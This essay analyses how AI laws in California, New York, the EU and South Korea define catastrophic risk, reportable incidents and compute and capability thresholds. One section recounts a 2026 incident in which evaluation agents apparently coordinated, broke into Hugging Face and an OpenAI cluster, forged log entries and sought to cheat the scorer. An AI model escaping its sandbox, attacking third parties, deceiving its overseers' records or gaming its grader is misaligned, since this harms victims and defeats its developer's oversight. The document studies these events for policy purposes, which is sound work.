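New York's final wording has the same figures for deaths and damage but narrows the loss-of-control provision. According to Mondaq, a model's evasion of control counts only if it happens "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Legislators presumably wanted to exclude minor failures of control, such as a model that keeps writing after its user tells it to stop. But the phrase is circular because it uses "catastrophic risk" to define catastrophic risk. A judge could avoid the circularity by reading "catastrophic risk" in that phrase as a reference to weapons and unsupervised crimes, though loss of control would then add little to the list. The change may affect few cases, since the definition already requires a risk of mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss.

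The RAISE Act, as the governor first signed it in December 2025, used the term "critical harm" instead. An earlier summary on Mondaq gives the threshold as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property". The casualty figure was twice California's, but other parts of the definition were broader. "Rights in money" might cover some of the lost business that California's wording leaves in doubt. The model also needed only to act with "limited human intervention", so the presence of an inattentive supervisor would have been a weaker defence.

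The EU AI Act defines systemic risk without a casualty figure. Under Article 3(65), the risk must stem from models' high-impact capabilities and be able to spread at scale through the chain of businesses that build on a model. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

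| Definition | Size of harm | How the harm comes about | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | Weapons assistance; unsupervised cyberattack or listed crime; evading control | AGORA |
| New York, final version, catastrophic risk | Same as California | Same, but evading control must demonstrate increased catastrophic risk | Mondaq |
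| New York, as first signed, critical harm | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property | Weapons; crime committed with limited human intervention | Mondaq |
| European Union, systemic risk | "Significant impact", with no figure | Any high-impact capability whose effects can spread at scale | AI Act, Article 3(65) |

With a numerical threshold, developers know what scale of harm the law covers, and an ambitious official cannot easily treat every chatbot error as a catastrophe. The threshold is easy to apply after an attack, when officials can count the dead, but harder to apply to a forecast. Suppose a company thinks that a certain attack would most likely kill 40 people, with one chance in ten that it would kill more than 50, the statutory figure. The company cannot dismiss the attack just because its best guess is 40. It has to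 take the probability of the attack, which is already uncertain, multiply it by one tenth, and decide whether the result is a "material" risk, a term with no number attached.

The European wording lets the Commission respond to harms that nobody thought to list, including violations of fundamental rights that cause no deaths, but it gives companies less warning of what officials will consider significant. The EU's code of practice reduces this uncertainty by naming four risks that its signatories must always assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

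### Critical safety incidents

California's other important definition describes events that have already happened. A "critical safety incident", which a developer must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, is any of the following:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make the model work, or changes or copies them without authority, and this results in death or bodily injury.
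2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk.

A single injury is enough to make stolen weights or loss of control reportable. Stealing the most capable model in the world would not trigger a report on that ground if nobody was hurt. Arnold and Llerena (2026) write in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that New York and Illinois define the term identically. They object that officials will learn little new from a law that mostly requires reports only after deaths or enormous damage.

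The act's whistleblower provisions cover somewhat more than the reporting duty because they define catastrophic risk in terms of foundation models of any size. An employee whose job is to manage such risks can therefore be legally protected for warning about a smaller model that the company's framework does not have to cover.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models ran with reduced safeguards, without internet access and, supposedly, without contact with one another. The company's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, were not running on these tests. OpenAI's models had never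 solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks may have had no solution.

OpenAI let two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and one from Redwood Research investigate on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents, each a separate run of a model, found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. Nearly all of those METR sampled at the busiest hour for joining sought information about the automated scorer, apparently to cheat it. They expected the scorer to read the record of their actions and fail them for using the wrong method. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their results.

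The agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July and obtained some private data before losing access two days later. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI traced it to its own tests, and it said so publicly the next day. By then, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. Neither its account nor METR's describes any injury or a loss anywhere near $1 billion.

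Two of the limbs therefore fail, because stolen weights and loss of control count only if somebody dies or is injured. The limb on materialised catastrophic risk comes closer to being met, because the agents carried out a cyberattack without human direction and escaped their developer's control, both of which are on California's list. But a court would probably say that a risk of mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss has not materialised until a loss of that size occurs, although a lawyer could point out that this limb requires only "harm" and sets no minimum.

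That leaves deception. Soon after OpenAI's disclosure, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the act "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. There is an argument for this reading. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described a test that "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". A company that asks its models to defeat security and switches off the safeguards that would stop them has arguably designed a test to elicit the subversion of controls. The agents also attacked Hugging Face to get a better score, so everything they did happened in the context of the evaluation.

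The other reading fits the words better. The exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", which here means deceiving the developer. Its obvious purpose is to let researchers deliberately provoke deception without having to report their own experiment. Arnold and Llerena point out that ExploitGym tests a model's ability to attack a specified target in a controlled environment, and METR found that the instructions restricted agents to one flaw in that target. OpenAI did not set out to learn whether its agents would break into another company.

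If a court accepted this, it would still have to find deception. Arnold and Llerena noted in July that the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR supplied evidence in August. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts it studied, agents had falsified entries so that the record showed one command while the system ran another. It also found that agents often reasoned about evading automated security checks, including OpenAI's.

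OpenAI would have good replies. The falsified entries that METR found were small trials, and in the cases METR saw, the agents said they were trying to fool the scorer. A scorer measures performance, so it is arguably neither a control nor a monitor. The agents rarely reasoned about hiding from people, and then only weakly. They got out by exploiting software flaws, which is closer to breaking in than to deceiving someone. The state could answer that a forged ticket deceives the railway even if only a machine reads it. METR's evidence also has gaps. METR had to rely on AI agents to read most of the transcripts, and its remit did not cover the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

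Arnold and Llerena think the hardest element to prove is that the incident demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. They consider a break-in with limited financial harm and no injuries far from mass death. But OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot". In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models* (Nolan, 2026), several experts said the models seemed to have reached the most dangerous level in OpenAI's own safety framework. Hundreds of agents sustained an attack on a real company for days, and a judge could reasonably infer that similar agents with a more destructive aim could do far more damage.

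The state must prove every element, so the limb is narrower than any single phrase suggests. If the state had a 60 per cent chance of proving each of the three disputed elements, and they were independent, its chance of proving all three would be about 22 per cent. The exclusion for evaluations is probably OpenAI's weakest defence, and the doubts about deception and increased risk are stronger.

The officials in charge decided that the event was not reportable. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The office later added that the act does not require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. Snow spoke 16 days before METR published its evidence of falsified records. No court has ruled on whether the event was reportable.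 Arnold and Llerena criticise the law because it requires a report only if an agent was deceptive, but officials need a report to find out whether it was.

Other definitions would have made the case easier. Under the first version of New York's act, a "safety incident" could be a critical failure of technical controls, or a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. The state would still have had to prove an increased risk of critical harm, but not deception. OpenAI has since proposed that California require developers to monitor models in training and testing for "serious incidents". Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company describing these as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. A court could apply that test to the Hugging Face break-in without counting victims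 or estimating the risk of a future disaster.

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) calls the break-in a real-world example of the systemic risk that the EU's AI Act was meant to address. That description seems right, but the Act's reporting duty depends on a separate term, "serious incident", which covers a single death, serious harm to property and serious disruption of critical infrastructure, among other things. The Commission would therefore still have to argue about how serious the damage to Hugging Face was.

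### Slow harm and shared causes

California's definition covers one large disaster better than many small ones. The state's Attorney General described the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. If, hypothetically, each of 80 break-ins had caused $20 million in property damage, the total would be $1.6 billion, but each would be a fiftieth of the statutory figure of $1 billion.

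The state could argue that attacks by the same model, through the same weakness and with the same goal, are a single incident. That might work for a coordinated campaign over a weekend, but it would be much harder to argue for unrelated break-ins over a year, because the word "single" has to exclude something. The small incidents would still help show that a larger one was foreseeable. New York's first definition of critical harm did not refer to a "single incident", and the EU's wording fits accumulated harm better because it covers effects that spread at scale.

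Another difficulty arises when a model helps with only one of several necessary steps. A group might need to complete five steps to make and release a biological weapon. If it has an 80 per cent chance of completing each of four steps and a 10 per cent chance of completing the hardest, its chance of completing all five is about 4 per cent. If a model raises the chance at the hardest step to 50 per cent, the overall chance rises to about 20 per cent. If the model raises the chance at one of the easier steps from 80 to 90 per cent, the overall chance stays below 5 per cent.

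A court should find a material contribution in the first case and probably not in the second, although the model helped with one step out of five in both. Nobody will have such precise probabilities in practice, but after an attack investigators may be able to show where the group was stuck and what the model told it. The developer could then argue that a published manual offered the same help, and would avoid liability if the manual's help was in fact similar.

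The group's own choices do not clearly break the chain of causation in California, because the definition covers a model that assists with somebody else's weapon. New York's first version held a developer responsible for another person's conduct only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the conduct was a reasonably foreseeable result of those activities, and reasonable precautions could have prevented or reduced the harm. Those conditions give a judge more guidance than "materially contribute", but the developer can contest each of the three.

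## Choosing which models and developers are covered

A developer has to know in advance whether it has any duties, although a court can decide after a disaster whether the event met the statutory definition. Whether a developer has duties depends on the law's trigger, which legislators could base on the computing power used to train a model, the company's revenue or spending, or the model's measured capability, estimated risk or number of users. They could also let officials designate models one by one.

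California's act suggests two criteria for comparing these options. When the state's Department of Technology reviews the act's definitions, section 22757.14(b) (reproduced by AGORA) requires it to consider how early a company can tell whether the law will cover it and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A trigger should also track danger, because otherwise it burdens the wrong companies, and it should be hard to avoid without making anything safer.

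These are rough judgements of how each trigger does on the four tests:

| Trigger | Can the developer know in advance? | Can an outsider check? | Does it track danger? | Can a company game it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, from its training plan | Mostly, from records of chip use | Roughly, and less well over time | Yes, for example by distilling a smaller model |
| Revenue | Yes, from last year's accounts | Yes, if the accounts are audited | Poorly | Not easily, if the law counts affiliates |
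| Research spending | Yes, from its budget | Mostly, though categories are disputable | Loosely | Somewhat, by relabelling costs |
| Measured capability | No, only after training | Only with access to the model | Well, if the tests are good | Yes, by testing weakly or not at all |
| Estimated risk | No | Hardly | Best in principle | Easily, if the developer makes the estimate |
| Number of users | No, only after release | Partly | Well for disruption, badly for weapons | Somewhat, by how it counts users |
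| Government designation | Only if officials publish clear criteria | Yes, if they publish the decision | As well as officials can judge | Not easily, though it can lobby |

Some of these triggers cannot be used for duties that begin during training, because they can't be measured until later. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a developer can estimate training compute while budgeting, but can evaluate the model only after development and learn its effect on society only after release. For example, a duty to guard a model during training cannot depend on how many people use it after release.

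User numbers are a better criterion for risks that grow with a model's reach than for risks such as the release of a pathogen, which takes only one user. The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, because a platform's influence grows with its audience. Similarly, a model that thousands of businesses rely on could do widespread damage if it failed.

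A trigger based on measured capability is closer to what legislators worry about, and it does not go out of date when developers learn to train models more cheaply. But a company would bring itself under the law by discovering that its model was dangerous, which gives it a reason not to test for danger, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. This objection is serious as long as the public depends on developers for most of what it knows about dangerous capabilities.

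A trigger based on estimated risk would require a probability that nobody has. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (2024) discusses the alternative of covering models that regulators do not yet understand. The US Toxic Substances Control Act treats chemicals in a similar way. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies have made in the country, and a manufacturer needs a licence for anything not on it. A similar AI law would stop covering models as officials came to understand them, but someone would have to decide when officials knew enough.

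Under designation, an official decides which models are covered. A recent order from the Trump administration sets up a voluntary scheme for "frontier models" and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models qualify, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. Designation lets the official respond to evidence that legislators did not foresee, but companies cannot plan around a decision that the official has not yet made.

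### Why legislators chose compute

Training compute is the only trigger that does tolerably well on most criteria and reflects something about the model itself, though it is not the best on every criterion. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues observe in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025) that models trained with more compute tend to perform better. Developers can estimate compute before training, and others can verify it afterwards. A high threshold also spares universities and small companies, because training at that scale costs millions of dollars.

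The threshold of 10²⁶ operations first appeared in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. *Legal Considerations* explains that the most capable models of the time had used no more than 5 × 10²⁵ operations, so no one knew how models above 10²⁶ would behave. Legislators used the threshold to cover the next generation of models, though Ball and Ramakrishnan note that no research had found models above it to be especially likely to cause a catastrophe.

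California's revenue threshold protects smaller companies. Legislators raised it from $100 million to $500 million in response to opposition to the bill, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). The figure includes affiliates' revenue, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by moving its models into a subsidiary with no revenue. But revenue measures last year's sales, not what a company can afford. A start-up that had raised $10 billion and sold nothing would escape the heaviest duties, whatever models it had trained.

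Coverage also depends on whether a law joins two triggers with "and" or "or". An early version of California's vetoed 2024 bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations or models that could be expected to perform as well as those, which reduces the risk of missing a dangerous model that was cheap to train. The final version covered only models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million, which reduces the risk of covering ordinary models once computing becomes cheap. The 2025 act applies its fullest duties only to developers that meet both its compute and revenue thresholds.

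### A worked example

Engineers usually estimate training compute with a short formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it trains on. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept this formula, about six operations per parameter per token, for many language models.

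Suppose a company trains a model with 300 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. That takes 6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and below California's 10²⁶.

An outsider could check the figure from the hardware. The guidelines also let a provider calculate it by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. The job would take about 63 days on 10,000 chips that each have a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and run at half that speed. A cloud company that rented out the chips would therefore have most of the information needed to spot a false report.

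The company then uses another 8 × 10²⁵ operations for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and is trained to repeat what scored well. This brings the total to 1.07 × 10²⁶. Because California counts later training, the model now exceeds the state's threshold, but only by 7 per cent. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 per cent, while California's act sets no margin. A developer that was unsure of its figures might comply to be safe. Another might stop reinforcement learning at 7 × 10²⁵ operations, which would keep it just below the threshold with a model that was almost as capable.

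The answer is less clear if one company publishes the original model and an unrelated company adds the reinforcement learning. The result is still a frontier model because the total exceeds 10²⁶. But the act defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power to train the model, and neither company has done so on its own. A court might attribute the first company's computing to the second, since the act counts the original run, but the second company could reasonably argue that the act covers neither of them. In the EU, the second company would be covered, because a company that modifies a model generally becomes its provider if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

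Finally, the company makes a smaller model by distillation, training it on the output of the larger one. The small model has 30 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, below both thresholds. But the EU's guidelines also count the computing used to generate training data that is not public, even if the developer discards some of the data. They don't count the computing that trained the larger model. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so if the 300-billion-parameter model generated all 15 trillion tokens, that would add 9 × 10²⁴ operations and bring the total to about 1.2 × 10²⁵, above the EU's threshold. If it generated only half of them, the total would be 7.2 × 10²⁴, below the threshold.

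| Model | Operations | EU threshold | California threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 billion parameters, original training | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | Above | Below |
| The same model after reinforcement learning | 1.07 × 10²⁶ | Above | Above |
| 30 billion parameters, training only | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | Below | Below |
| 30 billion parameters, including 15 trillion tokens written by the larger model | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Above | Below |

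### How a proxy fails

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), describes what happens when a legal rule relies unsuccessfully on a proxy. The rule may be overinclusive, covering things its purpose does not require, or underinclusive, missing things its purpose does require. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour has both faults, because people can drive safely at 60 and dangerously at 50. It is still a better rule than "drive safely", because drivers and police can easily apply it. Legislators can accept some mismatch between a rule and its purpose, but technological change may make the mismatch much larger than they expected.

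The American government had to keep raising the speed threshold in its export controls on supercomputers. The controls were meant to keep powerful machines away from countries that might use them to design missiles and nuclear weapons. In 1991 the government defined a supercomputer as one that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations a second. Foreign manufacturers were soon selling faster machines, so the rule cost American companies sales without keeping the machines from the countries it targeted. The Clinton administration raised the limit to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996 and 12,300 million in 1999. Three more increases in 2000 brought it to 85,000 million, over 400 times the original figure.

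Raising the limit could not stop buyers from assembling a forbidden machine from permitted ones. By the late 1990s, engineers could link large numbers of ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. The government kept using the measure until 2006.

Thresholds for training compute could also cover too many models and miss dangerous ones. As computing becomes cheaper, more companies will cross a fixed threshold with models that are no longer exceptional. Mondaq reports a projection of about 30 models above 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Meanwhile, better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with less computing. If the amount required halved every year, dangerous abilities that took 10²⁶ operations to reach in 2025 would take only 1.25 × 10²⁵ in 2028, far below the American threshold.

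Distillation weakens the link further because a small model can learn abilities from a larger one without as much training of its own. The computing power a developer uses to run a model after training also weakens it. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, improved its answers by reasoning at length first, and it did better on many tasks when it had more time. None of that extra computing counts as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that the smaller o1-mini, which the vetoed California bill almost certainly would not have covered, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics. They also doubt that dozens of small models working together are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less computing to train.

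They add that legislators would have to settle many questions about what to count. For example, they would have to decide whether repeated work counts twice when a training run fails and restarts from a saved copy, and whether all later use counts as training if a model keeps learning after release. The EU's guidelines answer some of these questions, but states with the same threshold in their statutes could answer them differently.

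Another objection is that compute thresholds ignore harm from less powerful models. Tech Policy Press' *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance* gives bias and disinformation as examples, and warns that companies may move their computing to places with laxer rules. The thresholds do miss those harms, but that is a reason to have other laws as well, since frontier AI laws address a narrower set of dangers. Moving computing is less likely to help companies avoid these particular laws, because the EU's duties apply to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever it trained the model. According to Mondaq, the American statutes likewise reach any developer whose models are accessible in the three states.

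Supporters of compute thresholds mostly accept that compute is an imperfect measure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends it as an initial filter that identifies models deserving further scrutiny, and Pistillo and colleagues say it should not be an end in itself. Arnold, Bullock and colleagues, in *Comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, suggest using capability evaluations alongside compute.

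This is a good reply to the complaint that compute thresholds cover harmless models, because a later test can release them. But it assumes that there is a later test, and it does not help with dangerous models below the threshold, which never reach one. California classifies a model as a frontier model based on whether it exceeds 10²⁶ operations, with no later test of how dangerous it is. The legislature acknowledged in the act's opening findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be needed.

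### How the EU classifies a model

The EU's AI Act comes closer to using compute as a first filter. A model has systemic risk under the Act if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission does not have to prove anything about the model's abilities at the outset, and the presumption stands unless the developer produces good enough evidence against it.

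The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. In its guidelines, the Commission expects providers to estimate the total before the main training run begins, because they have to reserve the computing power in advance. The company in the worked example would therefore have to notify before its 300-billion-parameter model existed. It would report the estimate to two significant figures and explain its method. Even with an estimate below the threshold, it would have to keep track of its computing throughout the model's life.

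When notifying the Commission, the provider may argue that the model does not present systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its evidence must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It can submit test results, or forecasts if training is unfinished, along with details of the model's design and data. It cannot rely on its safeguards, because the Commission regards them as a way of fulfilling the duties, not a reason for exemption. The duties still apply while the Commission considers the case.

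If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it must first let the provider see the file and respond. If it accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

The compute threshold is fixed at 10²⁵ operations, but the Commission says that "high-impact capabilities" does not refer to a fixed level, because the most advanced models keep improving. A provider whose model was trained with just over 10²⁵ operations should therefore find it easier to rebut the presumption each year. This spares providers of old, unremarkable models from unnecessary duties, but a model that could help a novice make a pathogen can still do so after better models are trained.

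The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the results of capability tests and the number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission could designate the distilled model if the model performed well enough or became popular enough. Its provider would take on the duties for models with systemic risk only once the Commission informed it of the decision, and could ask for a reassessment after six months if it had new reasons. If a provider fails to notify the Commission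 that its model has crossed the threshold, the Commission can designate the model anyway and fine the provider.

Most of the triggers in the table therefore have some role in European law. A company can use the compute threshold to determine early and fairly clearly whether it is covered, and officials can correct the result in either direction. But a provider below 10²⁵ operations cannot be certain that it will remain outside the law's coverage, and the Commission needs enough expertise to notice a dangerous model that nobody was obliged to report.

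### South Korea's threshold

South Korea set its threshold for "high-performance AI" in a decree, which the government can change without amending the AI Basic Act. The act and its Enforcement Decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) reports that the science ministry set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Operators of systems that meet it may have to carry out a risk management plan and measures to protect users.

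In South Korea, a model must reach the compute threshold and also meet every other criterion on a list, including using state-of-the-art technology, as ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains. The EU presumes systemic risk from compute alone and can also cover models below its threshold. South Korea's rule is therefore unlikely to burden a harmless model but more likely than the EU's to miss a dangerous one. When the law took effect, the government believed that no existing model qualified, according to Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*.

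### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan think legislators should regulate the large companies that make dangerous models instead of trying to describe the models themselves, an approach they call entity-based regulation. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

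Frontier AI seems to them more like banking than like drugs. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drug that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous through something its manufacturer does later. Bank regulators supervise the bank itself, since its products can become dangerous overnight if its internal controls fail. AI companies likewise constantly update the systems they run, and users depend on them for continuous protection against new attacks.

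Some dangers also have little to do with any one model. An employee might sabotage a company's safety systems, or a foreign government might steal a training method and build its own model with it. A company might own a capable agent that lacks information about biological weapons and a weaker model that has it, and the danger might come from using the two together. A law that covers models one at a time could easily miss all these cases.

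Regulating the company also avoids disputes over what counts as a new model. Developers constantly retrain, combine and adjust existing systems, so a law that requires a report on each new model has to define how much change makes a model new. An entity-based law could require a company to report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities it finds in its systems.

A company might try to stay below the threshold by dividing its spending among several firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat firms under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading companies. Their definition of the relevant spending could cause more trouble, because it covers work with the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing models whose abilities are comparable to human reasoning. Lawyers could argue about which salaries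 and chips served that aim, much as engineers argue about which operations count as training. Such disputes would matter more for a company near the threshold than for one that spends many billions.

The more serious objection is that a small company might produce a dangerous model cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach might then be inadequate, and say they have no very good answer for how to regulate AI behind the frontier. LawAI argued in 2025 that compute thresholds, combined with other measures, were preferable "at present" to thresholds based on the developer.

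The American statutes fall between the two approaches. Their triggers combine compute with revenue, and some of their duties concern the company's conduct, such as its internal governance and security. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider such a mixture a sensible intermediate step. But California's framework duty applies only to a company's frontier models. The distilled model in the worked example would not be covered, even though its maker was a large frontier developer and the model might have inherited dangerous abilities. An entity-based law could cover that model, but it would not cover an identical one that a small company had distilled from a model anyone could download.

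## Setting a capability threshold and testing whether a model has crossed it

Training compute helps officials decide which models to examine more closely, but two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ greatly in how much they would help an attacker. A law that reserves its strictest duties for dangerous models therefore needs a capability threshold. Setting and applying one requires deciding how much ability is too much and finding out whether a given model has it.

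### From an acceptable risk to a capability threshold

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, propose deriving the capability threshold from a limit on risk. A regulator or company first sets the highest acceptable probability of a given amount of harm. Analysts then build a risk model of how an AI system's abilities could lead to that harm, and use it to look for the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit. American nuclear regulators use risk limits in a similar way when deciding which safety measures to require of power plants in general.

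The numbers in this example are invented. A regulator decides that a model may add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills over 1,000 people. Its analysts then make some assumptions:

| Invented input | Value |
|---|---|
| Serious attempts at such an attack by groups using the model | 1 every ten years, or 0.1 a year |
| Chance that a group with a workable plan completes the attack | 1 in 200, or 0.005 |
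| Chance that a group would find a workable plan without the model | None |

The risk model is a multiplication:

added risk per year = attempts per year × chance that the model supplies a workable plan × chance that the group completes the attack

The added risk reaches the limit of 0.0001 when ability is 0.2, since 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.005 = 0.0001. The regulator therefore sets the threshold at the point where a model supplies a workable plan in 20 per cent of realistic attack scenarios.

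Nobody knows how many groups would try. If there were one attempt a year instead of one every ten years, the same calculation would put the threshold at 2 per cent. With one attempt a century, the threshold would be 200 per cent, which no model can reach, so no model would need extra safeguards. A tenfold error in estimating the number of attempts could make the rule cover a great many models or none.

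The limit is just as open to dispute. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of other industries and countries in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Adopting the most lenient limit would lower the threshold in the example from 20 per cent to 0.2 per cent.

Analysts also have to decide what to compare the model with. Koessler and colleagues generally prefer to count only the risk that AI adds. If a group with a search engine would find a workable plan 5 per cent of the time, the threshold rises to 25 per cent. But they note that it is unclear whether the comparison should include other AI models. If it does, and a rival's model already succeeds in 20 per cent of scenarios, a new model could reach 40 per cent without exceeding the permitted added risk, and the next could reach 60 per cent. The total risk would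 have tripled even though every developer stayed within the limit. California's definition of catastrophic risk avoids a similar problem by not treating information as already available if people can get it only from another foundation model.

No single organisation has all the information needed to estimate the risk. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do, while governments hold the intelligence about who might attack and with what resources. Companies also have a reason to produce low estimates. One remedy they suggest is to have a different group assess each step of an attack, so that nobody can easily steer the final estimate.

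Koessler and colleagues conclude that a risk limit should inform the choice of a capability threshold without dictating it. That seems right when changing one guess can change the answer so much. The calculation is still worth publishing, because anyone who objects to 20 per cent then has to say which input they would change. Doing the calculation also makes analysts consider how likely an attack is. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues thought that companies mostly asked only whether an ability could lead to disaster, which can make thresholds too strict.

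A capability threshold depends on a risk estimate, but Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from an association of leading developers, argues against applying the risk limit directly to each model instead. Aviation regulators can limit the chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have plenty of data and understand how aircraft fail. AI regulators lack both the data and the understanding, so the Forum calls capability thresholds an "effective compromise" between compute, which is easy to measure, and risk, which is what matters. In the example, testers can at least try to measure the 20 per cent, but they have no way to measure the number of attempts.

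The compromise has drawbacks, some of which the Forum concedes. Capability is an indirect proxy for risk and may not account for how people will use a system after its release. A model that only a hundred vetted laboratories can use and a model that anyone can download might both score 25 per cent, although far more attackers could get hold of the second. A risk limit can use the same unit for biology and hacking, but a capability score of 20 per cent in one may carry a very different risk from the same score in the other. The Forum also leaves open how to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, which a court would have to decide.

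### Turning the threshold into a test

Suppose a statute adopts the 20 per cent threshold. Testers draw 100 attack scenarios at random from a large pool, and biologists judge whether the model's plan for each would work. They find that 14 would.

That is below the threshold, but a different hundred scenarios might have given a different score. For 14 successes in 100, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 8 to 22 per cent. The method used to calculate this range captures the true success rate in about 95 tests out of 100. A model whose true rate was exactly 20 per cent would score 14 or lower about one time in twelve.

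The line falls inside the interval, so the result depends on who bears the burden of proof. The duty applies if the developer must rule out the dangerous capability, but not if the regulator must prove it, because the test does neither. With 56 successes in 400 scenarios, the success rate is still 14 per cent, but the interval narrows to roughly 11 to 18 per cent, which is enough to rule the capability out.

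| Result | 95% interval | Duty applies if the developer must rule the capability out? | Duty applies if the regulator must prove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 of 100 | 8% to 22% | Yes | No |
| 56 of 400 | 11% to 18% | No | No |
| 26 of 100 | 18% to 35% | Yes | No |
| 104 of 400 | 22% to 31% | Yes | Yes |

The burden of proof decides only the cases that the data leave open, but it also affects how much data anyone collects. If the regulator has to prove the capability, a developer with a dangerous model benefits from running a small test. The developer of a model with a true success rate of 26 per cent would escape the duty about six times in ten with 100 scenarios, but less than two times in ten with 400. If the developer has to rule the capability out, a small test hurts the developers of safer models. The developer of a model with a true rate of 14 per cent would succeed only about a third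 of the time with 100 scenarios, but about nine times in ten with 400, and so would have a good reason to pay for the larger test.

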